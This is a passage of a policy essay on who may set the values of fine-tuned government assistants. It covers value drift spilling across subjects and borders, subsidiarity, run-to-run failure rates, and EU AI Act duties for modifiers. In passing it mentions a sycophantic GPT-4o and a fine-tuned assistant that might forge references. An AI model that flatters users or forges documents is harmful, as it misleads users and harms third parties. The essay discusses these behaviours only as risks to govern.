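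A body can partly foresee and confine the changes, though few-shot previews and mixing in ordinary questions both gave uneven results in Graham and colleagues' experiments. Training does not affect the public until the operator releases the model. Before then, the service can run its release test and discard the model if it fails, although the test covers only the subjects its staff thought of. The difficulty of predicting the changes is therefore a much stronger reason not to release an untested model than not to train one.

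The argument also depends on the unstated premise that changing an answer amounts to deciding the question. But public bodies often cause side effects outside their remit. A highways agency that builds a bypass changes house prices in nearby villages, and people don't regard this as setting housing policy. The agency may have to study and publish such effects, but it does not need authority over each one.

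Unlike a bypass, an assistant answers under the service's name. A user who asks about prison sentences and gets a lenient answer may reasonably take it for the government's view. The service could have the assistant decline questions outside its field, but that would not stop its accuracy, flattery or refusals from drifting within the field.

The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a body with a limited remit exceeds its authority when it releases a fine-tuned model under its own name without checking, as far as it can, what else the fine-tuning changed.

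### Spillover across subjects and across borders

When the employment service's assistant becomes more lenient on prison sentences, the change affects the service's own users, but nobody authorized it. A national body such as the parliament or the justice ministry has the authority to decide how a government assistant discusses sentencing, and it could approve the change or order the service to reverse it.

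Spillover across jurisdictions is what economists call an externality, because it affects people who have no part in the decision. If the service publishes its fine-tuned model, agencies in neighboring countries might build on it, or train their own models on its output and so reproduce its stance. Their users would then get views on prison sentences approved by another country's parliament, which does not represent them. Safety erosion can also harm people abroad when the assistant is only used locally. For example, if the assistant starts forging references, an employer in another country may receive one.

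Subsidiarity divides authority between levels, such as a country and the European Union, so it doesn't help much in deciding which ministry should approve a shift from one subject to another. It does imply that the decision should be made within the country, since the people affected live there. Decisions about an externality that reaches other countries should be made at a higher level, because no single country represents everyone it affects.

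*Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025) stresses that subsidiarity allows higher levels to intervene when necessary, if they can justify it. It also applies the principle further down than governments usually do, treating the user as the lowest level of control, below the community and the platform. On this view, the employment service should leave its users any choice they can make for themselves.

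If subsidiarity assigned authority by capacity alone, a leading developer would gain authority over one subject after another, because it can train and test a model better than almost any public agency. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes this problem for a higher authority that outperforms every lower one, where the condition that the lower level has failed is "trivially satisfied". The paper bases its principled objection on self-determination, since a community may legitimately prefer to govern itself even where somebody else would do it better.

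Self-determination justifies a country's control over its own assistant, but it doesn't justify harm the assistant does elsewhere. Requiring all assistants to refuse the same minimum set of requests, while letting each country choose other values, would respect that difference. *Positive Alignment* similarly argues that some central control is compatible with safety, but not with a positive view of how people should live.

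Supporters of local fine-tuning can reply that developers' training spills over too. The sycophantic GPT-4o and the goblins both came from OpenAI's training, and no public chose the starting model's views on prison sentences. *Positive Alignment* calls this a democratic deficit, in which a handful of scientists largely dictate the values of leading models. A developer's mistake is also an externality from the start, because it reaches every country that uses the model.

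This reply is correct, so spillover is not a reason to leave all values to developers. Nor is it a reason to let the employment service add unapproved changes of its own. A decision about who sets values should compare the two sets of side effects. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a question of governance, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. By that standard, a local model with a small, known drift may be preferable to a global one whose values fit the country badly. The developer's one clear advantage is that millions of users will quickly expose a serious fault.

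### When the people affected accept a side effect

Another reply is that a side effect needs no further justification if the operator measures and discloses it and the people it affects accept it. This is a good answer for spillover across subjects, because acceptance gives the operator the authorization it lacked. But individual consent is a poor way to get that authorization, since a job seeker who depends on the service can hardly refuse to use its assistant over a shift of 0.12 on sentencing. Acceptance by an elected or otherwise accountable body is more meaningful. For spillover across borders, the operator would need acceptance from abroad.

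Nobody can accept a risk that the operator has not measured, and current documentation rarely includes the measurements needed. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) surveyed the model cards (the descriptions published with models) of a random sample of 300 fine-tuned language models. Most cards listed the training settings, and more than half gave the random seed. But only three reported results from more than one training run, and none reported how often a run fails.

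Such failures can be common. When the researchers repeatedly trained one model to detect false answers, changing only the random seed, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, some to near chance. Almost no run scored near the average, which lay between the two groups. This was a classification task, so the result does not show how much value drift would vary between runs.

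They propose a "recipe card" that states the required level, who chose it, how many runs the trainer made and how many missed it. It also gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. If no run misses, the limit at 95 percent confidence is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of runs)

Suppose the employment service retrains its assistant every year and counts a run as a failure if the answers on prison sentences move by more than 0.05. Ten runs without a failure put an upper limit of 26 percent on the failure rate. Bringing that limit below 5 percent would take 59 such runs. For a single release, the service can test the finished model directly, but a parliament asked to approve yearly retraining needs to know the failure rate.

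The people who accept the risk also need to understand what changed. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes an example record of a change in which fine-tuning cut the share of answers recommending urgent care from 29.0 to 10.8 percent. The record traces part of the drop to one layer of the model and lists what remains unknown, such as the training step at which the drop began. A health official could act on the two percentages without understanding layers.

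### Who chooses and who tests

Operators and states can divide the work of setting values in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the values | Who trains | Who tests for spillover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-run fine-tuning | Operator | Operator | Operator, with limited vendor checks | Operator may lack the skill and access to test well |
| Developer fine-tunes to a local specification | Operator or state | Developer | Developer, unless the contract adds an outside tester | The public may see neither the examples nor the results |
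| Menu of tested options | Operator, from a fixed list | Developer or an independent body | Whoever offers the menu | The author of the menu limits the choice |
| Prompts alone | Operator | Nobody | Operator | Effects can fade in long conversations |

Letting operators run their own fine-tuning gives them the most authority, but it also leaves them to do the testing, often with the fewest resources for it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that an organization that modifies someone else's model may lack the access or information to find the risks it has created. The original developer cannot predict every modification. Operator-run fine-tuning is also becoming harder to buy as OpenAI closes its self-serve fine-tuning.

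In a negotiated deal, the developer does the training, as with the version of ChatGPT reportedly in preparation for the United Arab Emirates. The developer knows the starting model and has the resources for matched controls and repeated runs. But it works for a customer who may care only whether the assistant follows the official line. The state also needs the developer's consent to each policy. A justice ministry can approve or reject a drift in the model's answers on sentencing only if the contract requires the developer to report results outside the target domain.

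With a menu, the developer would train several versions in advance, perhaps one that favors published pay scales, one that favors individual negotiation and one that presents both. It would publish each version's results on all the tested subjects, so an operator could see the side effects before choosing a version. If 20 countries chose among four versions, four rounds of testing would cover all of them.

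Whoever writes the menu would still have a great deal of power. A country whose policy fits none of the four versions would have to take the nearest one, and the labels might reflect another country's politics. *Positive Alignment* suggests a way for communities to write the options themselves. Local groups and professional bodies would form cooperatives that turn their norms into modular "alignment wrappers". But a module made by fine-tuning, such as a set of LoRA matrices, could still change the model's behavior outside the intended domain.

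When prompts work, they avoid most of these difficulties. In Graham and colleagues' economics experiments, a few examples in the prompt produced most of the intended shift. Operators can also disclose a prompt as a page of instructions that any citizen can read, which they can't do with a set of weights. For many local aims, such as citing national law or recommending published pay scales, an operator should have to show that a prompt is not enough before fine-tuning the model.

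Prompting is less reliable for aims that conflict with the model's existing tendencies. Liscio and colleagues found that when assistant and user disagreed, the value the model initially favored usually prevailed. An assistant without instructions tended to follow the user's preferred value, and instructing two of the three assistants to favor that value had little further effect. Prompts may therefore be weakest when a state's policy differs from both the model's defaults and the user's wishes, which is when the state most wants local values.

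How long a value should last also matters. Varshney and colleagues distinguish general values, which apply at all times, from contextual values, which are tied to a particular time or context. They associate general values with fine-tuning in advance and contextual values with methods applied while the model answers. Their example is a mental health assistant that might adapt to individual needs and new practices in the United States but follow more stable norms in China. A pay policy may change after the next election, so it belongs with the contextual values. A service that sets the policy through a prompt can change it in an afternoon.

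### Legal duties of those who modify a model

European Union law mostly leaves the choice between these arrangements open. The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Public authorities can be providers too. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

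Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, an organization that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this criterion. An organization whose modification does meet it has duties limited to that modification, such as documenting it and summarizing the added data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

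A short calculation shows how far the employment service is from that threshold. The usual estimate of training computation is:

computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Suppose the starting model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The service trains three times on 200 question-and-answer pairs of about 300 tokens each, which makes 180,000 tokens and about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. The threshold is about 28 million times higher, so the service would have to write about 5.6 billion answers to reach it.

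If the service doesn't know and cannot estimate how much computation the original training took, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still more than 400,000 times what the service used.

Yet the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a model's values have shifted. Fine-tuning on 200 answers was enough to shift GPT-4.1 in every political and social category that Graham and colleagues tested. An organization that trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens of weather records would pass the indicative threshold, even if the model's values hardly changed.

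Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because the Commission's underlying test concerns generality, capabilities and systemic risk. An assistant that has become more lenient on prison sentences can do the same tasks as before. If a very powerful model became less safe, that might count as a change in systemic risk, but a shift in its political views probably would not.

The computation threshold is practical because an organization can calculate before training whether it will cross it, and small operators know at once that they are exempt. A threshold based on behavior would require every operator to test its model to learn whether the duty applied, and the result would depend on the choice of questions. The Act already has a concept closer to a behavior-based threshold, "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*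 notes that the definition includes no numerical limit.

The rules for training a model on the same 200 answers depend on who does the training. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the one-third threshold applies only to downstream organizations. Fine-tuning by the original developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's life cycle, so the developer's existing duties still apply. If an operator trains through a developer's online service, the Commission considers case by case which of them made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. An operator that downloads a model and trains it alone will usually have no provider duties for the modified model. The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* advises such operators to record why their changes stay below the threshold.

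An operator can also take on duties because of what its system is meant to do. The AI Act classes certain uses in employment as high-risk, including filtering job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a prompt template to make a general chat system rank CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without training anything, because it changed the system's purpose. The employment service's 200 answers would not by themselves make it such a provider if its assistant only gives general advice. If the service later let employers use the assistant to shortlist candidates, the high-risk rules could apply.

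Intermediate cases are unclear, such as Schnurr's example of staff who use a general assistant to summarize CVs but rank the candidates themselves. General-purpose systems also lack an initial assessment against which a regulator could judge a later change. The duties for high-risk uses such as employment start on December 2, 2027, after a postponement (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

Setting a general-purpose model's values through prompts does not trigger the computation thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing rules based on such thresholds impose duties on training but none on inference, the stage at which a model produces its answers. Other laws may still apply. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), those who deploy modified models can be liable for defective products under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. That could help a user injured by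 bad medical advice, but a slanted answer about sentencing does not cause the kind of damage that product liability covers.

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with the risks from modified models: duties on those who modify them, duties on the original developers, or voluntary guidance and clearer rules on liability. They recommend starting with guidance and including modification risks in the rules for original developers. They would then place direct duties only on modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level, since broad rules could burden many small organizations. Their proposals address dangerous capabilities and weakened safeguards. Similar rules could catch an assistant that forges references, but a public body that wants to prevent political drift would have to add its own requirement to test for it.
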